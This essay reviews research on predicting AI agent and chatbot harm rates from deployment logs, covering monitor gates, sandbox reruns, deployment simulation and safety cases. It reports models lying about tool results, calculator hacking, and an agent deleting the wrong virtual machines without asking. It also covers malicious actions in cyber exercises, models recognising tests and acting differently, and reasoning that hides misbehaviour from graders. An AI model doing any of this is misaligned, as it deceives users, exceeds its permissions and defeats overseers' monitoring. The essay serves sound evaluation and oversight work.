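Zhao and colleagues use no weights. In their main example, a monitor scores each of an agent's tool calls for risk, and a gate acts on the score. A stopping gate ends the episode (one recorded run) when the score exceeds a threshold. A retry gate blocks the call and lets the agent try something else. The company has a log from a gate that let every call through, and wants to know how often harm would occur with a stricter gate.

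Their toy episode has four steps, with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate with a threshold of 0.94 would let the first two calls through and block the third. The third step is therefore the first deviation, the earliest point where the old and new gates act differently on the same recorded input. Before that step, the log shows exactly what would have happened with the new gate. How much it shows from that step on depends on the case.

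- The episode agrees. No score exceeds the threshold, so both gates act alike throughout and the logged outcome stands.
- The new gate stops the episode. The log shows any harm before the stop. It cannot show what a stop costs, because no logged episode contains one, so the company has to declare a value. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task with no further harm.
- The episode continues. A retry gate lets the agent act after a refusal, and the log contains no refusals. The company needs similar logged cases, new runs, or worst-case bounds like Manski's.

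The harm rate under the new gate is the sum of three parts:

P(harm) = P(agrees, and harm in the log) + P(stopped, and harm before the stop) + P(continues, and harm).

A stopping gate ends the episode, leaving no later steps to estimate, so the company can evaluate it even if the log contains no randomness. This works only for gates stricter than the logged one. If the old gate had stopped the toy episode at the third step, the company could not tell from the log what would have happened at the fourth step under a more lenient gate. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise companies to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe.

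The calculation also rests on two assumptions that cannot be verified from the log, because the log ended before the change. The first, invariance, is that everything the change leaves in place stays the same. This fails if a vendor quietly updates the model under the same product name. The second, no anticipation, is that neither the agent nor anything else in the system responds to news of the change. This fails if a company mentions the new gate in the agent's instructions, or if it tells its users and they then hand over riskier work.

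### Two retry gates in a sandbox

The largest experiment used an agent that solved tasks by typing commands in a sandbox. The rules forbade the agent from accessing the network, raising its own privileges, and changing or destroying files outside two folders. An episode counted as harmful if the agent ran a command that broke a rule.

Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes with no effective gate and ran the same tasks live with each of two retry gates. While logging, they saved a snapshot of the sandbox before every step with a high risk score. They could then restore the sandbox to the point where a gate would first have refused a call, refuse that call, and let the agent continue. Before reading the live results, they fixed their predictions and set a margin of 1.5 percentage points for a prediction to count as a match.

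The stricter gate, gate 2, agreed with the log in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 contained harm. In the other 2,929, it would have refused at least one call. In 92 of these the refusal came at the last step, so the agent had no chance to retry, and 23 of the 92 already contained harm. That left 2,837 open episodes. If all of them ended in harm, the rate would be

(387 + 23 + 2,837)/7,200 = 45.1%.

If no harm ever followed a refusal, the rate would be 10.0%, from harm that occurred before one or in episodes without one. A longer log would not narrow this range. When Zhao and colleagues ran the open episodes from their snapshots, 730 contained harm, which gives

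(387 + 23 + 730)/7,200 = 15.8%.

The table compares this and some simpler estimates with the live results.

| Estimate of the harm rate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone, worst-case bounds | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log, ignoring the new gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Log, treating each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log, deleting refused calls but keeping later steps | 31.1% | 19.0% |
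| Log plus reruns of open episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Only the reruns came within the margin. Zhao and colleagues had declared that they would approve a gate if the data showed, at 95% confidence for each condition, a harm rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and declined gate 1, the same decisions they would have made from the live results. Someone who treated refusals as stops and took the estimates at face value would have got both decisions wrong, because that shortcut understates both the harm and the success that follow a refusal.

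The reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as the two full live tests. They cost about half as much as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably, which is a fairer comparison. But these figures exclude the cost of collecting the log. If Zhao and colleagues had collected it only for this purpose, the log and reruns together would have cost more than twice as much as the smaller live test. The method therefore saves money mainly for companies that already have a suitable log with snapshots. It also exposes no users to the new gate while the company is deciding.

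Reruns are efficient because they concentrate on the episodes whose outcome is in doubt. Zhao and colleagues derive the smallest average number of runs that any valid test needs. With gate 2's figures, perfect snapshots and a 5% risk of error in either direction, their formulas give about 23 reruns to show that the harm rate is below 25%, compared with about 107 live episodes. The saving can be larger for rarer harms. Suppose a new gate would first act in 1% of the coding company's sessions, and 3,000 independent reruns of such sessions show no harm. By the rule of three, the harm rate in those sessions is below 0.1%, so they add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate.

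More reruns cannot remove the error caused by imperfect snapshots. If reruns can differ from live episodes by up to γ in their chance of harm, and a share m of episodes is open, the overall estimate can be off by up to mγ. No number of reruns can certify a gate whose estimated rate is less than mγ below its limit. Gate 2 was 9.2 points below its limit with 39% of episodes open, so the reruns could have been off by up to about 23 points without putting the gate over its limit. With a limit of 17%, they could have been off by only about 3 points. In all four of the project's tests of retry gates, live harm was higher than predicted, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. These errors are small, but a company close to its limit should not assume that they cancel out.

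### What a log has to record

Replaying logs under a stopping gate doesn't require rerunning the agent, but the logs must record the step at which harm occurred. In the toy episode, the gate would have acted too late to prevent harm at the second step, but in time to prevent it at the fourth. If the log records only that the episode was harmful, we can't tell whether the gate would have prevented the harm.

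Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this omission. Using 300 logged episodes that recorded when each harm occurred, they could certify a harm rate below 6.4% for a stopping gate. Without the times, they could certify only a rate below 15.9%. They had to count 37 episodes as harmful instead of 12, because in the other 25 the harm might have come before the stop. In a second log of 1,000 episodes, omitting the times raised the upper bound from 5.1% to 11.1%.

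They also prove that a log is sufficient for calculating the part of the harm rate that does not depend on continuing episodes if and only if any two episodes with the same record contribute equally to that part. A company can use this condition to decide what to leave out of its logs, for privacy or to save space. It needs the monitor's scores, or whatever it would take to recompute them, but not the old gate's decisions. It can omit the time of harm if it keeps the tool calls and has a program that can find the harm in them. In an airline-booking simulation, Zhao and colleagues recovered the timing this way in all 1,200 episodes. A company cannot use this method if it stores no tool contents, as in Claude Code's default settings.

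With the right records, replay predicted harm rates under stopping gates well. In one test the predicted rate was 3.9% and the live rate was 3.0%. In the airline simulation the rates were 46.3% and 46.2%, but that gate reduced harm by only about 5 percentage points, so a match within the chosen 3-point margin is weak evidence. Stopping gates were no harder to replay in longer episodes. With a retry gate, however, the share of episodes that still agreed with the log fell from 77% at the first step to 57% by the fortieth, and the bounds on the harm rate widened to between 4.3% and 47.3%.

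### A new model, a second agent and an announced gate

Replacing the model leaves much less of the log usable than tightening a gate does. Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, with the same seeds (the numbers that fix the software's random choices). The new model reproduced none of the episodes, while the old model reproduced all 99. Even the old model reproduced only one or two when they changed its numerical precision or the low-level code that ran it. They therefore could not use the old log to determine how any of the episodes would turn out with the new model, though the new model was not necessarily more dangerous.

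*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) examines what happens when an evaluator reuses an agent's log to predict outcomes under changed conditions. Gonuguntla interrupted a coding agent partway through a task, rebuilt its environment, and let either the same model or a different one finish. When a different model took over early, its next action differed from the log in about three quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the later situations in the log still applied. An evaluator that predicted each outcome from the new model's own logged attempt at the task missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that did not happen.

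Some of the divergence was noise, since one of the two models departed from its own log in more than 90% of cases even when it wasn't switched. Gonuguntla therefore compared every switch with a run in which the same model continued, and the switches still produced clearly larger differences. The evidence about success is much weaker because the models were small, solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, and produced only five informative cases.

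Software can detect some of these departures. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a testing tool that runs part of an agent live and supplies recorded outputs for the rest. It reports an error if the new run makes more or fewer of the recorded calls than the original run did, but it does not detect when the agent makes the same calls in a different order.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether results for an agent working alone carry over to a shared workspace. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second continued in the same folders for up to eight. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 relays, compared with 17.8% of runs when it did the same tasks from a clean start. Starting it from a snapshot of the first agent's finished work gave just under 12%, close to the relay rate. The clean-start test overestimated the risk here, but files left by another agent could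 also make a task more dangerous.

Testing the agents separately also understated how often both would break the rules in the same relay. Multiplying their individual rates gives about 2%, but both broke the rules in 8.5% of relays, probably in part because some tasks made both more likely to do so.

Zhao and colleagues tested the no-anticipation assumption by running 400 tasks with a stopping gate that the agent's instructions did not mention, and the same 400 with instructions that announced it. The gate stopped 153 episodes in the first group and 181 in the second, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 12.0). Replaying logs from runs without the announcement predicted stops adequately for the unannounced gate but not for the announced one. The agent behaved differently when the gate was announced, but each group had ten harmful episodes. Anticipation of the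 gate may not have caused the change in behavior, since other additions to the instructions might have had a similar effect.

### How far the results reach

All these agents used open-weight models from one family, Qwen, with 14 or 27 billion parameters, and they worked in a sandbox or a simulated airline office. None tried to evade oversight. An agent that did could behave well in any rerun it recognized as a test, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to bound the risk from such agents. They also did not test their assumption that a stopped episode causes no further harm. In real use, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

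Restoring a sandbox is easier than restoring a customer's situation. Zhao and colleagues checked each snapshot by comparing its files with the original, but a real coding session may also depend on a live database, a website that has since changed, and a user who will not answer the same question twice. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, also restores saved states, but it uses a simulated user who gives new replies instead of repeating recorded ones. A replayed run can diverge from the original, for instance when a command uses the network, and *SecondChance* treats any outcome that depends on the divergence as unverified. A company could do the same, but it would also need to validate its simulated users.

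### Creating the missing situations

The case for experimenting on agents is older than agents based on language models. In 2021, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind posed six questions about small agents in simple grid worlds and argued that observation alone could not answer any of them (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*).

In one test, two agents walked through a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the left or right end. The floor was grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each type of floor always went with the same pill location. When the pill was on the left, both agents went left 99.6% of the time. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. One agent still followed the pill 99.6% of the time. The other went to a pill on the left only 53.6% of the time, because it had learned to choose by the floor. A log from the ordinary mazes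 would not have revealed this, as with the agent that went to the coin's old place.

Another experiment tested whether an agent remembered a cue from the start of a corridor. Two agents reached the correct end almost every time, although one had no internal memory. It kept to the wall on the correct side, using its position as a reminder. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other. The agent with a memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

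Zhao and colleagues' results suggest when the argument for manipulation applies. They could evaluate a stopping gate from the log without predicting any new choice by the agent, because they knew both gates' rules and had declared the value of a stop. They needed new runs when the change would show the agent something the log lacked, such as a refusal or another agent's files. Like the push toward the opposite wall, each rerun created a situation that had not occurred, and the agent's response supplied the missing data. New runs can thus fill gaps in the log's coverage, whereas reweighting can only change how much each logged case counts.

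The experimenter still has to think of the right situation to create. Déletang and colleagues call this the main difficulty of their method, and admit that the misleading floor was easy to spot in a maze but that such causes will not be easy to spot in general. Results from one new situation may also be a poor guide to the next. Another of their agents, trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room, collected 98.6% of rewards there, but 71.1% when the researchers moved them to the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

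## Forecasts from production traffic that were checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model to forecast how often the next model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after release. The results are the strongest evidence so far that a company can use a deployment log to predict the behavior of a changed system. Experiments in mazes and sandboxes can explain why a log fails to predict behavior under changed conditions, but they don't show how well logs predict the behavior of products with millions of users.

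### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
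4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. This share is the forecast. The graders here are language models with written instructions.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

For example, a user might ask about trains to Lyon, get a list, and then ask which is cheapest. The simulation keeps these three messages and has the new model answer the last one. This runs the new model on logged conversations instead of reweighting the old model's replies.

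Let h be the opening of a conversation. Then

forecast = Σ_h P_old(h) × P_sim(harm | h, new model),

real rate = Σ_h P_new(h) × P_real(harm | h, new model).

These formulas resemble the transport formula, with openings in place of groups of patients. The forecast relies on two separate invariance assumptions, that users will have similar conversations with the new model and that the new model behaves in the simulation as it does in real use. Coverage must also hold, because an opening missing from the sample adds nothing to the forecast. The forecast does not require the new model to behave like the old one, because the experimenter chooses which model answers.

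The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

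The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### How good the forecasts were

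The simulation's forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Williams and colleagues compared them with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison was possible for nine kinds of disallowed content over three model changes. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

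Three of the misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

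The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

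The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Nobody could have learned the new rate from GPT-5.2's log without running the new model. But on average over all 20 kinds of behavior, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue (p = 0.66).

That test scored each forecast p by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where K of the N sampled replies showed the misbehavior. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds, but common misbehaviors have the most influence on the average. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out.

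Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviors are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the same median error for the forecasts from all releases together.

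For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than assuming the old rates would hold in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most when deciding on a release. That is reasonable, but selecting those cases afterwards favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in them. Before release, a company doesn't know which rates will change that much.

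The evidence that simulation beats Challenging Prompts at forecasting rates also depends on which version of the forecasts one tests.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 analysis | p, against unchanged rates | p, against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Blind forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One error had weakened the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts, and another had understated how often GPT-5.2 fabricated facts. The team therefore does not treat the final result against Challenging Prompts as confirmatory.

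### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later used conversations with GPT-5 to simulate that release and found that their automated audit would have caught the behavior in advance. This was possible because users had already asked GPT-5 the questions that provoke the behavior, even though GPT-5 had never responded to them in this way.

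The same behavior produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Its real rate was 21 times the predicted one. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate).

The first factor compares two simulations of the same model with different conversations, which shows how far the forecast was off because users' conversations had changed. The second compares simulation with real use within a single deployment, which shows how far the simulation itself was off.

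With a perfect simulation, no forecast for any kind of misbehavior would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore have been off by a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

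The assumption about conversations roughly held, but the assumption about the simulation failed badly for at least one behavior. In performative prediction terms, the forecast estimates the decoupled risk, which leaves out users' reactions to the new model. The first factor measures the error from that omission and from any other changes in conversations, such as seasonal ones, and this error was moderate in these releases.

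The two errors can also cancel out and so go unnoticed. Suppose the old conversations provoke a misbehavior twice as often as the new ones, and the simulation shows it half as often as real use does. The forecast will then be exactly right even though both assumptions are false.

A company can test the simulation before release by running the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the results with the real rates, which it already knows. OpenAI reported this test for GPT-5.5 in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.6. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also compared the simulation of the new model with the simulation of the old one, which cancels the simulation's errors only if they affect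 both models in the same way.

Nobody can test the assumption about conversations this way, because the new model's conversations do not exist before release. The log gives some indication of how fast conversations change. For the typical kind of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within a release than from one release to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time, but suggest that using only the most recent conversations would improve forecasts.

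Later forecasts are harder to assess. OpenAI published estimates of the same kind for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the estimates with the real rates.

### Whether the model can tell a simulation from real use

The forecasts would also not hold after release if the new model recognized the simulation as a test and behaved differently. According to OpenAI, such awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioral tests. Using the openings of real conversations should reduce the problem, since they contain few signs of a test.

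Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

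They also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it might be graded or monitored. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests. For both these thoughts and explicit statements about being tested, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

For ordinary chats, these results greatly weaken the common objection that models can recognize tests before release. They don't rule out that a model notices a difference without writing it down, or that a more capable model notices signs that GPT-5.2 misses. Rates of suspicion can also be similar for the wrong reason. A comment under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, so a simulation with fewer such surprises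 could arouse less suspicion than real use.

A newer model showed a larger gap in agentic work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but several models had produced that traffic, so comparing it with Astra's rate does not isolate the effect of the simulation. Thoughts about oversight in general were almost equally common in simulation and real use. Still, if one model mistakes a simulation for real use, a company cannot assume that the next model will too.

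### Coding agents with simulated tools

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to forecast, so Williams and colleagues used a second language model to generate the tools' responses.

The test used roughly 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replaced it in the simulation. The model that simulated the tools had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services.

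A judge, also a language model, then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. This result depends on the judge's skill, and a convincing continuation could still contain too few harmful actions. A more direct check is to simulate the old model and compare its rates of misbehavior with the recorded rates. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, the rates agreed just about within the margin of error.

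OpenAI partly tested an agentic forecast with its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulation had predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user wanted to delete, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the work running on them. But some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of Sol. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than the ChatGPT results about how well a new model's behavior can be forecast from an old model's logs.

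For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal tasks and found 34 with serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. The company warns that these figures do not directly measure safety for outside customers, whose work differs from its employees'.

The halving also depends on the grader detecting misbehavior equally well in both models. The grader relies on the agents' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehavior than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could come from the grader missing more of Astra's misbehavior. Comparing the forecast with real traffic would not expose this, because the same grader would miss the same kinds of misbehavior there.

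### Public conversations instead of private logs

All these results come from OpenAI, which owns the conversations, made the forecasts and graded the replies. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work on the same data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations to forecast misbehavior by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The WildChat conversations involved different users, years and models, so this is a fairly severe test of the assumption about conversations.

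A companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covers five models instead of three, adding GPT-5 and the older o3, and 19 kinds of misbehavior instead of 20, so its figures differ from the paper's. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 appeared at a rate similar to its real one, although the public chats predated the behavior by at least a year.

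The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll elsewhere give an average error of 3.6-fold for eight kinds of misalignment that include these six. The two figures cannot both be ordinary averages of the same errors, so the 37 may reflect a few extreme misses. Weak forecasts for agentic work would be expected if the sampled conversations covered too little of it. About two thirds of them contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

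Outsiders usually cannot see a model's written reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper and from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in the post. The error rose more for some kinds of misbehavior. It roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. They caution that the judge may favor OpenAI's models, and that both methods may mostly measure common faults such as made-up facts. Agreement between the two tests also doesn't show how often any of the other companies'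 models misbehave in real use.

### How large a change the evidence covers

A company could try to turn such a forecast into a certificate by adding a safety margin. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was more than twice the forecast for 5 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. A fourfold margin would have covered every kind except calculator hacking. With that margin, certifying a rate below 0.02% would require a forecast below 0.005%. But all 20 forecasts came from one release and one simulation, so an error in the software could affect many of them at once. Estimating how often a fourfold margin is enough would require results from many releases.

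The change between source and target was also modest in these tests, since each new model replaced a similar one in the same product, for much the same users. Williams and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do or access. For example, if a new model can book flights, people will ask it to, and the old log will contain few such requests.

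Rare harms are also hard to forecast this way. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure misbehavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. They add that even this would fail if the danger came from something the new model can do that the old conversation openings do not provoke, much as testing misses a hidden trigger that never occurs in the test data.

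The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar detection threshold. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. If the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times, and at most ten new kinds exist, then we can rule out with 95% confidence any new kind that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 replies.

Tests that create unusual conditions can produce very different results from a sample of ordinary traffic, which contains few such conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. In the simulation of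 employees' tasks, only 34 of 54,218 showed serious misbehavior of any kind. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so it may take malicious actions less often in reality than it did in the first set of runs.

For the coding company, deployment simulation is best suited to cases where it replaces the model but keeps the same users and permissions. The old model's harm rates alone would give little basis for a forecast, but the logged requests would still be useful, and the company could first check its simulation on the old model.

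The method could also help a little with the plan to give everyone write access. The log already contains requests from newcomers, though only from read-only sessions. The company could replay these requests in a sandbox where the assistant can change files, and so test rather than guess how it would use the new permission. The company would still not learn which requests newcomers would make once they had write access, or how carefully they would check the edits.

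## How a safety case can state and check the assumptions

The coding company has to assume whatever it cannot learn about newcomers from replays. It writes these assumptions down in a safety case, with the evidence for each, so that other people can look for mistakes before users run into them.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including car making and healthcare, later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The terms vary slightly between methods. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines claims, arguments and evidence. Most safety cases also state a context and some assumptions.

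- The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "fewer than 0.5% of write sessions cause harm".
- The evidence consists of facts that people can check, such as 20 harms in 10,000 logged write sessions.
- The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.
- The context is the use and setting that the claim covers, such as experienced users working with the current model.
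- An assumption is a further statement that must be true for the argument to work, such as "the monitor notices every lost file".

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version of the method, in which every step of the finished argument must be deductive, so that if the statements below a claim are true, the claim must be true. A log of past sessions never guarantees anything about future ones, so the company has to add a side claim to close the gap, for instance that newcomers' sessions go wrong no more often than those of experienced users. That side claim needs its own evidence. Until somebody finds it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest inserting a placeholder that visibly marks the gap.

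A defeater is a stated reason why a step in the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, although the claim may still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. "No newcomer in the log had write access" undercuts the company's argument, while "newcomers in a pilot lost files in 3% of sessions" would rebut it. The case's writer must search for defeaters and record them. For each one, the writer must then show that it does not apply, change the system or the case to remove it, or knowingly accept the remaining doubt.

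Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend for evidence e and claim c is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The measure is positive if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and zero if the evidence is equally likely either way. In one example, engineers have a program that judges whether test results are correct. They validated it thoroughly on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed a little. The old validation does not show how the program handles the changed requirements, so without further information the measure is zero.

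The coding company's log can fail in the same way. Let c be the claim that newcomers with write access cause harm in fewer than 0.5% of sessions. If newcomers' results are unrelated to experienced users' results, the log is equally likely whether c is true or false, and the measure is zero however long the log is. The company may reasonably believe there is some connection. If it thinks a record this good has a 60% chance when c is true and 40% when c is false, the measure is 0.2. But those percentages come from the company's judgment about newcomers, and it has to defend them separately.

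### Six assumptions behind a claim from a log

A company that carries a logged harm rate into new conditions may rely on as many as six assumptions.

| Assumption | How to test it | What the company can still claim if it fails | When to withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanisms: sessions of a given kind go wrong as often in the target as in the source | Run the target system on logged tasks, then in a small live trial | The harm rate in the source, and in the target for kinds of session whose mechanism has not changed | Sessions of the same kind go wrong more often than the log predicts, or the vendor changes the model |
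| Coverage: every situation that matters in the target occurs in the source | Count logged sessions for each combination of user, task and tool expected in the target | A rate for situations in the log, and worst-case bounds for the rest | Situations missing from the log become more common than the claim allows for |
| No unmeasured confounder: nothing unrecorded affects both the condition and the harm | Assign the condition at random to some users and compare their harm rate with the logged one | A forecast that holds while people get the condition for the same reasons as before | Users who get the condition at random have more harms than those in the log |
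| No anticipation: nobody acts differently because they know of the change | Announce the change to a random half of users or agents | A forecast for a change that nobody knows about | Behavior shifts between the announcement and the change |
| Bounded feedback: people's reactions change the data by at most a stated amount | Run two settings side by side with randomly chosen teams | The rate at settings where people have already adapted | Requests change by more than the stated amount |
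| Equal detection: the company finds the same share of harms in source and target | Plant known errors in both, or audit random sessions that looked clean | A rate of reported harm only | Audits find that the target's monitor misses a larger share |

Not every claim needs all six assumptions. The company's unrecorded reasons for granting write access, for example, matter only if it changes its rule for granting that access. A limit on feedback helps only if the company can put a number on it, as in the bound that multiplies the sensitivity of the data by the size of the change.

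Unequal detection is easy to overlook because it can make a worse deployment look better. Suppose 0.2% of write sessions cause harm in the source deployment, and experienced users report 80% of these harms. In the target deployment, 0.3% of write sessions cause harm, but newcomers report only 40%. The recorded rate then falls from 0.16% to 0.12% while the true rate rises by half. The company could estimate the share of errors users report by planting 200 harmless errors of a known type in each deployment and counting how many are reported.

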